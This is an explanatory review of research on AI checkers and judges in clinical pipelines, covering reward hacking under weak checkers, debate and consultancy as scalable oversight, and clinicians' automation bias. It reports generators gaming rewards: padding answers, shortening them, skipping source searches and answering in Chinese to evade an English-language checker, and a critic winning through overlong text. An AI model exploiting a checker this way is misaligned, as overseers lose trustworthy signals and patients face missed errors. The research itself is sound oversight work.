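Using a better checker, gpt-oss-120b, solved only part of the problem. The outside models preferred the trained generator's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained generator's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so training encouraged the generator to add material and gave it little incentive to leave out anything doubtful.

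Developers can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which a stronger judge from another model family scores the generator's answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise but the stronger judge's do not, the generator is probably learning to score well with the training judge without giving better answers.

### How added advice can hide a missed emergency

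How a reward combines criteria can also do harm. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one is to tell the patient clearly to call an ambulance. An answer that does this and meets four other criteria scores 5 out of 10, while one that omits the instruction but includes eight pieces of routine advice scores 8.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter generator trained on medical rewards of this kind. Its score on the usual sort of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, that test whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. A model applied the physicians' criteria, so these scores are not clinicians' own ratings. One answer advised calling 911 only after more than 2,000 characters.

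The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9 without changing the wording of the criteria. Rewriting each group and adding conditions that void its credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8. Halving the permitted answer length instead raised it only from 26.0 to 27.1, so answer length was not the main cause.

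Even the best of these rewards left the generator well below its starting score of 54.1, because the generator could still make up for failing one group by earning credit in another. Training on example answers without a checker raised the score to 66.3. A developer who has good example answers may therefore do better to train on them directly.

### Four checkers as medical rewards

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkers as reward signals for training a 7-billion-parameter generator that looked up medical sources before answering. Each checker labelled the claims in an answer as supported by the sources, contradicted by them or neutral. Supported claims raised the reward, contradicted ones lowered it, and neutral ones had no effect.

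One checker, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, labelled at least 97% of claims neutral, so the generator could learn almost nothing from its verdicts. This was partly because the system had cut the sources down to one or two sentences. Supplying longer extracts raised the share of claims labelled supported from 0% to 36%. A much smaller classifier, trained to compare medical statements, labelled 54% of claims supported from the short extracts.

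GPT-4o-mini labelled 86% of claims supported, but the generator had found shortcuts. Its answers shrank from an average of 394 characters to 130, because shorter answers contain fewer claims for the checker to reject. A penalty for short answers helped, but the generator then stopped searching for sources on 98% of questions. A bonus for searching fixed that. Later, the generator began answering in Chinese, which the English-language checker could not assess properly, until it was instructed to answer in English.

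Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderately approving checker produces better answers than a highly approving one. Their evidence for this is weak, although the shortcuts are clear. On a measure of similarity to physicians' answers, the generator scored 0.600 with the small classifier and 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini, in one training run each. It scored 0.599 with the checker that called nearly everything neutral, up from 0.538 before training, so most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the training, such as the reward for matching known answers. With a different generator, the checker that had called nearly everything neutral gave the best score of the four.

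The small classifier is one of the few checkers in this research that were clearly weaker than their generators. Using it as a reward did no obvious harm, but it improved the answers little or not at all.

### Choosing prompts by a judge's score

A team can get the same effect without training a model. If it tries many prompts for an AI scribe and keeps the one whose notes a judge scores highest, it selects partly for notes whose faults the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore argue that a judge used to choose between versions becomes part of the treatment it was meant to measure.

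The reason is that a prompt's score combines the real quality of its notes with the judge's error. Let *Q* be the variance of real quality across the prompts, *E* the variance of the judge's error, and *C* the covariance between the two. If quality and error are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality from choosing a high-scoring prompt is

quality gain = score gain × (Q + C) / (Q + E + 2C)

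If quality and error vary equally and independently, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. If the judge tends to overrate worse notes, quality can fall as the score rises. With *Q* = 1, *E* = 4 and *C* = −1.5, a prompt that scores 4 points above average produces notes 1 point worse than average. This could happen if the judge gives long notes higher scores and the extra length makes urgent instructions harder to find.

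The formula applies to both prompts and trained versions of a model, because in each case the team sees only the score. Training repeats the selection in many small steps, and automated tools now search through prompts in a similar way.

In one of Afrasyab's studies, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to the main judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that looked only at the main judge's safety score would have adopted the prompt without knowing that it made diagnoses less accurate.

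### An independent test for each change

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that a team test any change driven by a judge's scores against the version it would replace, using a sealed set of cases not used in development. The assessors would have no role in building the judge or choosing the new version, and would not know which version produced each output or how the judge scored it. The team would set the acceptance standard in advance and examine harms and results for different patient groups separately.

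A sealed test set works only while it stays out of development. If a team revises its prompt after seeing the results and then tests the new prompt on the same cases, the team is now using those cases to choose prompts too. For broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse, the proposal also requires a trial in the clinic, with rules agreed in advance for returning to the old version.

Such tests could be expensive when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new prompt had raised the error rate from 1% to 2%, clinicians would need to review about 2,300 outputs from each version, by a standard sample-size formula. A hospital could do this for a major update but could hardly do it for every small change to a prompt.

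If a developer claims that a judge's labels can replace clinicians', Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend training two copies of the same model on the same cases, one with the judge's labels and one with clinicians', and comparing them on clinical measures that don't depend on the judge. They found no prospective study that had done this. The closest study, *ClinAlign*, compared rubrics revised by physicians with automatically drafted ones, but only on benchmarks.

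## Debate before a weaker judge

A weak checker might do better with help from another strong model. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. A judge too weak to find an error alone might still recognise it once one of the debaters has pointed it out.

In the earlier potassium example, the judge must decide whether an order for 40 mEq is safe for a patient with advanced kidney failure. The chart records the kidney failure among several hundred other entries. In an ordinary check, the judge reads the draft and the chart on its own, confirms that the dose follows the rule, and may well check nothing further.

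In consultancy, one strong model, the consultant, argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. A consultant defending the order can truthfully say that the level is low, the arithmetic is right and the protocol calls for this dose. The judge can ask about anything, but it will ask about the kidneys only if it already suspects a problem there.

In a debate, an opponent argues that the order is unsafe and quotes the kidney result with its date. The judge then only has to look up that result and recognise that it makes the order dangerous, instead of working out which entry matters.

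An opponent can also mislead the judge. If the patient's kidneys are healthy, an opponent that must argue that the order is unsafe will look for another objection, perhaps a blood-pressure drug that slightly raises potassium. The objection may be true but too minor to stop the order, and a weak judge may not know that.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Many later experiments use weak models in place of people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early benchmark on nine sets of two-answer questions. The debater was Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

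Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Letting the judge answer alone was a stronger baseline, and whether debate beat it depended on whether the judge already had the facts.

In the reading tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But all four judges did best when they were given the article itself. A hospital should probably give its checker the chart before it has other models quote from it. Ghafouri's results also suggest this.

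The judges had the same information as the debaters on questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. On these questions, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than alone, probably because it was too weak to use the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged copies of itself.

Kenton and colleagues then looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, as a generator defending its own draft would. A lone consultant persuaded the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the strong model, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. The strong model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. A clinical generator that is right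 99% of the time would give the judge more correct drafts to reject and few wrong ones to catch, so the errors caught might not justify the correct drafts lost.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested an arrangement closer to a clinical pipeline. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether the answer was right and argued for its view, so it was free to agree with the proposer. A weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and ruled the answer correct or incorrect. For comparison, the judge also ruled on answers that the proposer defended without a critic.

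The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, in which the solver infers the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. Software could mark the answers to both. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers, so a judge that passes every answer scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
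|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. The capability gap does not explain why these pairs did not improve. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each solved 8 to 9 percentage points more of the problems than their judges did, but only the Qwen judge benefited.

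Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues measured this by comparing the critic's verdicts with those the judge gave when it saw the answer but no arguments. In the two pairs that gained nothing from debate, the critic and the judge scored almost the same. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but this alone did not make debate helpful.

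The judge also had to check the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairs that gained, it had done so in at least 91% of the debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% when only the proposer argued to 31% when a critic joined, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to recognise impossible requests but used the wrong minimum. The judge passed it after trying the examples supplied with the problem. When the critic gave a small case in which the program would accept a total of 3 although the true minimum was 5, the judge worked through it and rejected the program. In the failure, the critic correctly warned that a program broke when the input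 was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the code handled zero separately, and passed the program. A clinical judge could fail in the same way by stating that a patient's kidney function is normal without opening the test result.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairs that gained, judges who saw only that message agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. In the 2024 benchmark, there was also no significant difference between one round and three. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that wrote and defended its own answer did not produce the same gain. A developer could therefore start with one draft, one critique and one verdict before adding more rounds.

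That first message changed the judges' errors in different ways. Qwen3.5-35B caught 35 percentage points more of the wrong answers than when it saw the answer alone, and its false-alarm rate barely changed. Gemini 3 Flash caught 20.5 points more, and its false-alarm rate fell by 12.3 points. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting many correct answers. The critique cut its false-alarm rate by 33.3 points, but it also caught 8.5 points fewer of the wrong answers. The change in Opus could be the most valuable of the three in a clinic where errors are rare, because most flags there are false alarms.

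The judges that gained ended up within three points of the critic's own score, which makes it less clear why a hospital would need the judge. In debate research, the weak judge makes the final decision because people may not be able to trust the strong model. But a hospital that already runs a strong critic could act on the critic's verdict with similar accuracy. The weak judge would be worth adding if it caught the critic's mistakes, but the overall scores give little reason to think it caught many.

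A stronger judge also gains less from having a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the 122-billion-parameter model as judge, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the debate score stayed at about 0.83. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The 14.0-point gain also depended partly on the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt reduced it to 7.3 points.

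Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test the condition before building anything. On a sample of cases with known answers, the critic should classify drafts clearly better than the judge does alone. The developer can then read some of the judge's explanations to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims or only repeats them.

### Training a generator against a critic

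Debate may be more useful in training, where a generator can learn to exploit a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The generator's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 67%, and soon overtook it.

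When the judge worked alone, the generator's reward kept rising while its answers got worse and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The researchers then added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. The same model was trained as both generator and critic. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training with the judge alone.

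Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A 150-word limit prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. In a clinic, a critic that always won would make the judge flag every draft.

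### Human and AI judges on science questions

The results for AI judges are less encouraging in the many factual disputes where, unlike in code and mathematics, a judge can't test an objection by working through it. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

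| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

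The gain for people is probably smaller than it looks. They started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic. Participants who dropped their first answers and guessed again would have moved the score towards 50%. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it could not improve in this way. Even so, people did somewhat better than chance after a debate, and their more confident answers were more often right. In a larger group that included people who went on to discuss the debate, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

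The AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could help them little and might lead them to abandon correct answers. The accuracy of Gemma, one of the weakest judges in the experiment, fell to roughly the level of guessing. A hospital might choose a model like Gemma as a cheap checker. The two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly.

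### Letting the models settle their disagreement

If a weak judge can't follow an argument between strong models, it may help to have the models resolve it first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using expert-level exam questions from many fields. They kept 620 cases where two strong models gave different answers and exactly one was right. In each round, the models identified the point their disagreement depended on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, read the exchange and chose an answer.

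The judges averaged 62.1% with this method, called Disagreement Resolution, and 49.2% with a debate in which neither model could change sides. Tossing a coin between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, so these debates did not help the judges choose the correct one. The judges averaged 57.0% when they read separate arguments from the two models, with no exchange between them. Disagreement Resolution helped the weakest judges most. With one pair of strong models, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with it than with debate, while stronger judges scored about three points lower.

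The judges contributed very little to these results. When the two models reached agreement, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always taking the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the whole procedure. The judge also does not protect against the models agreeing on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The test excluded questions that both models initially got wrong, and those shared errors would be among the most dangerous in a clinic.

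Disagreement Resolution combines a judge with a group discussion, in which models read one another's views and revise their own. Papers often call such discussions debates too, but each model in a discussion both argues and votes, while debaters before a judge can only try to persuade the judge. A correct minority in a discussion can therefore abandon its answer, as some of the small judges in SLMJury did.

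Carro and colleagues found the same problem among larger models. After a debate, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the question until they agreed, and the share of correct group decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. The researchers had told some of the judges to hold false beliefs, so the percentages may not apply to an ordinary panel. Larger panels of different models gained from discussion, but they did not have to reach agreement.

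### Debate about clinical notes and health claims

The test closest to a clinical pipeline uses debate to find planted errors in medical notes. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two copies of a model act as experts, one given passages from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other from WebMD. Each decides whether the note contains an error, and if they disagree, each replies to the other's argument. A third copy acts as the judge. Fixed rules can then overrule the judge, mostly by passing a note that it would have flagged.

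The researchers tested the system on 597 exam-based notes from MEDEC, of which 311 contained an error. GPT-4o played every role in the main experiment. The table gives results for prompts that included example verdicts, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 28% | 11% | 57.3% |
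| Debate without medical sources | 80% | about 70% | 55.9% |
| Full BLUEmed system | 64% | 25% | 69.1% |

Debate alone was barely better than flagging notes at random. The full system, which added the sources and the rules for removing false alarms, did far better. The researchers did not test those additions without debate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from debate. With a single prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the full system in the first round of MEDEC tests. Those tests also included hospital notes, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to pay for four to six model calls per note.

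BLUEmed also has no weaker judge, because the same model argues and decides. When small open models filled every role, accuracy ranged from 48% to 60%, while flagging every note would have scored 52%. The judge cannot compare an expert's claim with the note, a check that seemed necessary in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. It receives the arguments and the medical sources but not the note, which is meant to keep it from forming its own opinion too early.

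*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a weaker judge. GPT-4o argued about 121 contested COVID-19 claims, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The human judges were members of the public, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, in which a lone consultant argued for one answer. When judges had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% kept it.

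The comparison somewhat favours debate because its judges were more practised and probably better at weighing arguments. For the debates, the researchers chose 51 of the 68 people who had already taken part in the consultancy sessions, based on their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning.

Among AI judges, the small Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after a debate and GPT-4o 69.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen did 19 points better with debate than with consultancy. This is the best evidence that a weak judge can use a debate on a health question, but debate only sometimes made Qwen more accurate than it was alone. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when told to judge as a person with a particular background and set of beliefs, so the way a developer prompts the judge may matter more than its size. The judges also could not open the sources, so they had to rely on the debaters'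 quotations. Finally, the result may not carry over from general claims, such as those about masks, to decisions that depend on the patient, such as whether a potassium order is safe.

### What a medical test would need

No published study appears to have tested a weaker judge on debates about a stronger model's clinical notes or orders. The positive results for weaker AI judges come mainly from code, logic puzzles and mathematics, where an objection is often easy to test. To find out whether those results carry over to clinical work, researchers would need errors that a strong model made on its own and a judge measured to be less skilled at the same clinical task. The judge would also need the patient's chart, because otherwise the test would partly measure how well the debaters quote from it.

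The most informative comparison would include the judge alone, the judge with the generator's defence, the judge with a single critique, and the critic's verdict with no judge at all. If the critic's verdict alone did as well as the others, the weak judge would add expense without improving the results. Clinicians who had not seen any of the verdicts would decide which drafts were wrong.

The test would also need a realistic share of correct drafts. In many debate experiments, one side always defends a wrong answer. In a clinic, a critic that had to attack every draft would argue against 990 correct orders to expose 10 wrong ones. If it persuaded the judge to reject 5% of the correct orders, it would cause about 50 false alarms, and at most a sixth of the rejected orders would be wrong. The critic should therefore be free to agree with the draft.

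A judge who knows that the generator is usually right may weigh its arguments differently. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4. They told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Some participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy on the questions it had got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

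Omissions should be counted separately because a critique could help most with them. Once a critic names the missing fact, the judge can search the note for it. But the critic would have to notice the omission first, and the ordinary judges in Fox and colleagues' tests could barely do that.

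## How clinicians respond to AI output that seems to have been checked

In most clinical pipelines, a clinician reads the draft after the checker has passed it. The clinician may read it less closely because another system appears to have checked it, an effect called *false reassurance*. If the clinician then misses a wrong order they would otherwise have caught, the checker has made the patient less safe.

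Output that seems to have been checked can mislead clinicians in two ways. In the earlier example, the checker passes an order for 40 mEq of potassium for a patient with advanced kidney failure because it has no access to the kidney results. One physician sees the results and feels uneasy, but signs because two models seem to agree. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Another physician never opens the results because no warning appeared. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error. A remedy that helps physicians who set evidence aside may not help those who never see it.

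### Following a wrong suggestion

In the best-known experiment on wrong suggestions, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

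| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. But nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the table doesn't show how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy. Part of each gap between accuracy with right and wrong suggestions comes from the help the right ones gave. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below that level.

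Experience gave more protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated it as normal in 63% of readings with or without AI. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the contrast with Dratsch and colleagues' result could be partly chance.

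The experiment closest to a language-model pipeline is a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group got the suggestions unaltered. The researchers put serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately.

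Bad advice still affected the physicians despite their training. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The trial also compared bad advice with ordinary advice, not with no advice.

Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. Clinicians may therefore treat a checker's approval much as they would a colleague's, which would be reasonable if the checker were as good as the colleague.

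In these experiments, the clinician received one wrong opinion. When a checker in a pipeline approves a wrong draft, the clinician seems to have two opinions that agree. Because models often make the same mistakes, the checker's approval may add much less evidence than it seems to.

### Looking less closely when nothing is flagged

When a checker misses an error, it usually gives no sign of it. The closest research predates language models. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers from the UK screening programme reviewed 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and decided which women the clinic should recall for further tests. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. It had marked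 nothing in nine of the cancer cases and only the wrong place in another 11.

The readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in an earlier trial where they and other readers used the same software. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers had 19 other readers judge them without the software.

| Cases | Recalled with software | Recalled without software |
|---|---|---|
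| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks | 8% | 13% |
| Normal cases with no mark | 6% | 12% |

The gap was widest for unmarked cancers. Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. When those six cancers were excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

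The researchers ran the second study only because the first had surprised them, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers without software also recalled more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, even though the marks should have helped the other group find them. That difference of 9 percentage points was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the readers without software may have been more willing to recall patients in general. Subtracting it from the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers would leave 16 points, which is still a large effect.

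When the software marked nothing, readers recalled about half as many cancers and about half as many normal cases. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the case was normal. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have stopped searching too soon, or may have noticed something odd and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. In the second case, the missing mark affects readers much as a wrong suggestion would.

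This was partly sensible, because the software made about two marks per case on average, many of them on harmless features, so a case with no marks was less likely to contain cancer. But the software performed much worse on this set of cases than on the ones the readers knew. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found it more useful than before because it distracted them with fewer marks.

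A hospital could create the same situation by upgrading the model that generates output but not the model that checks it. If the new model's errors are subtler, the checker will flag fewer of them, and clinicians who see fewer warnings may conclude that the system has improved.

Modern AI seems to have a similar effect. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten UK screening readers as they judged 60 cases, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these cases (0.44, down from 0.47).

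The lack of AI marks may not explain the whole fall. On normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers raised fewer false alarms in the second round, although the marks should have encouraged more. They may have become less inclined to recall any patient, perhaps because they had seen the cases before or had got used to the test. All the readers used the AI second, so the study can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of a second reading.

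Reassurance may work partly by saving time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%, both in relative terms. This could be a good trade-off in screening, where nearly all the women are healthy. It would be a worse one for a clinician reviewing medication orders, where one missed overdose may matter more than many needless queries.

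Reassurance can also raise a clinician's confidence without changing the decision. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When residents changed only their confidence, it was usually because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed the rating, they were more likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

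### Messages that say all is well

The mammography software gave no output for cases it classified as normal. A clinical pipeline may go further and put a "verified" label on every draft that passes. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested something close to this with 152 university students, who looked for cancers that the researchers had added to normal mammograms. Each student judged 300 images, 30 of which had a cancer. A message beside the image gave the supposed result from detection software, which was right about two-thirds of the time.

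In two of the four experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, so images the software did not flag were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Students missed more cancers when every image had a message. The difference between how often they missed unflagged and flagged cancers was also larger, while false alarms were about the same. They missed the fewest cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present") and appeared only on images the software flagged.

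This is a reason for a clinical pipeline to show warnings but leave out the "verified" label. The students weren't clinicians, however. The experiments suggest that telling users when output has passed a check is worse than saying nothing, but because no group worked without the software, they don't show that it is worse than having no checker.

A model can also make its answer look checked by visibly correcting itself. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared AI answers to 315 cases. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with search and other tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. With tools, o3 first chose adenosine, the usual treatment, then checked whether the drug was safe in asthma, found a guideline and switched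 to verapamil. The version without tools stayed with adenosine.

The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases. Yan and colleagues attributed a quarter of these preferences mainly to visible self-correction, and 45% to citations of guidelines or research. But a model can correct one mistake and leave another, and a self-check that looks thorough can still catch very few errors. The small models in Jin and colleagues' tests accepted most of their own wrong answers.

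Yan and colleagues also report that the physicians ranked 23.9% of the wrong answers from o3 with tools first for trust, and they describe this as over-reliance. That description overstates the result because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, even if all three were wrong. Three equally convincing wrong answers would each come first a third of the time. The physicians also ranked 105 of the model's 110 correct answers first. The study shows that visible checking appeals to physicians, but it is weak evidence that such checking misleads them.

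The claim that a checker's approval makes clinicians miss more errors in AI-written notes and orders is inferred from studies of mammogram reading, where readers search an image, and from studies of students. A physician reading a note has a different task, because the note may contain nothing that looks wrong. A trial could test the claim directly by giving clinicians the same faulty notes with no label, with a "verified" label, or with a list of what the checker had examined, and counting the errors each group caught.

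### When a checker leaves the clinician worse off

Whether false reassurance outweighs a checker's benefit depends partly on its sensitivity, *s*. Let *g* be the increase in the clinician's chance of catching an error when the checker flags it, and *d* the decrease when the checker passes it. Then

change in share of errors caught = s·g − (1 − s)·d

The checker does net harm if *s*, the share of errors it flags, is below *d* / (*g* + *d*), where *g* is how much a flag raises the clinician's chance of catching an error and *d* is how much a pass lowers it. If *g* is 20 percentage points and *d* is 32, the fall that Taib and colleagues measured, the checker must flag at least 62% of errors to avoid net harm. This threshold is only an illustration, because the 20 points are invented and the 32 come from a test with unusually many AI errors.

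In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the checker found 70% of one generator's 50 errors and 40% of a stronger generator's 10. With these figures, the clinician would catch about two more of the first generator's errors than without a checker, but about one fewer of the stronger generator's. Switching to the stronger generator would therefore make the checker slightly harmful, even before counting the time spent on false alarms.

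The result can also differ by type of error. Ghafouri's judges were much better at catching orders for the wrong patient than misreported values. If clinicians relaxed their own checks equally for both, the judges would help with the first type but make the second more likely to be missed. Clinicians are unlikely to know which errors a pass covers unless the system shows them.

When a checker passes an AI output, the drop in errors caught can be largest among careful clinicians, because they would have caught the most unaided. A clinician who would catch only 5% of errors can lose at most 5 percentage points, while one who would catch 80% could lose far more. This fits what Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) found in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, a reanalysis of the earlier trial of mammography software, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases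 with and without it. The software helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones. The original analysis had found no significant effect on average, so a hospital that looks only at the average could miss the harm to its best clinicians.

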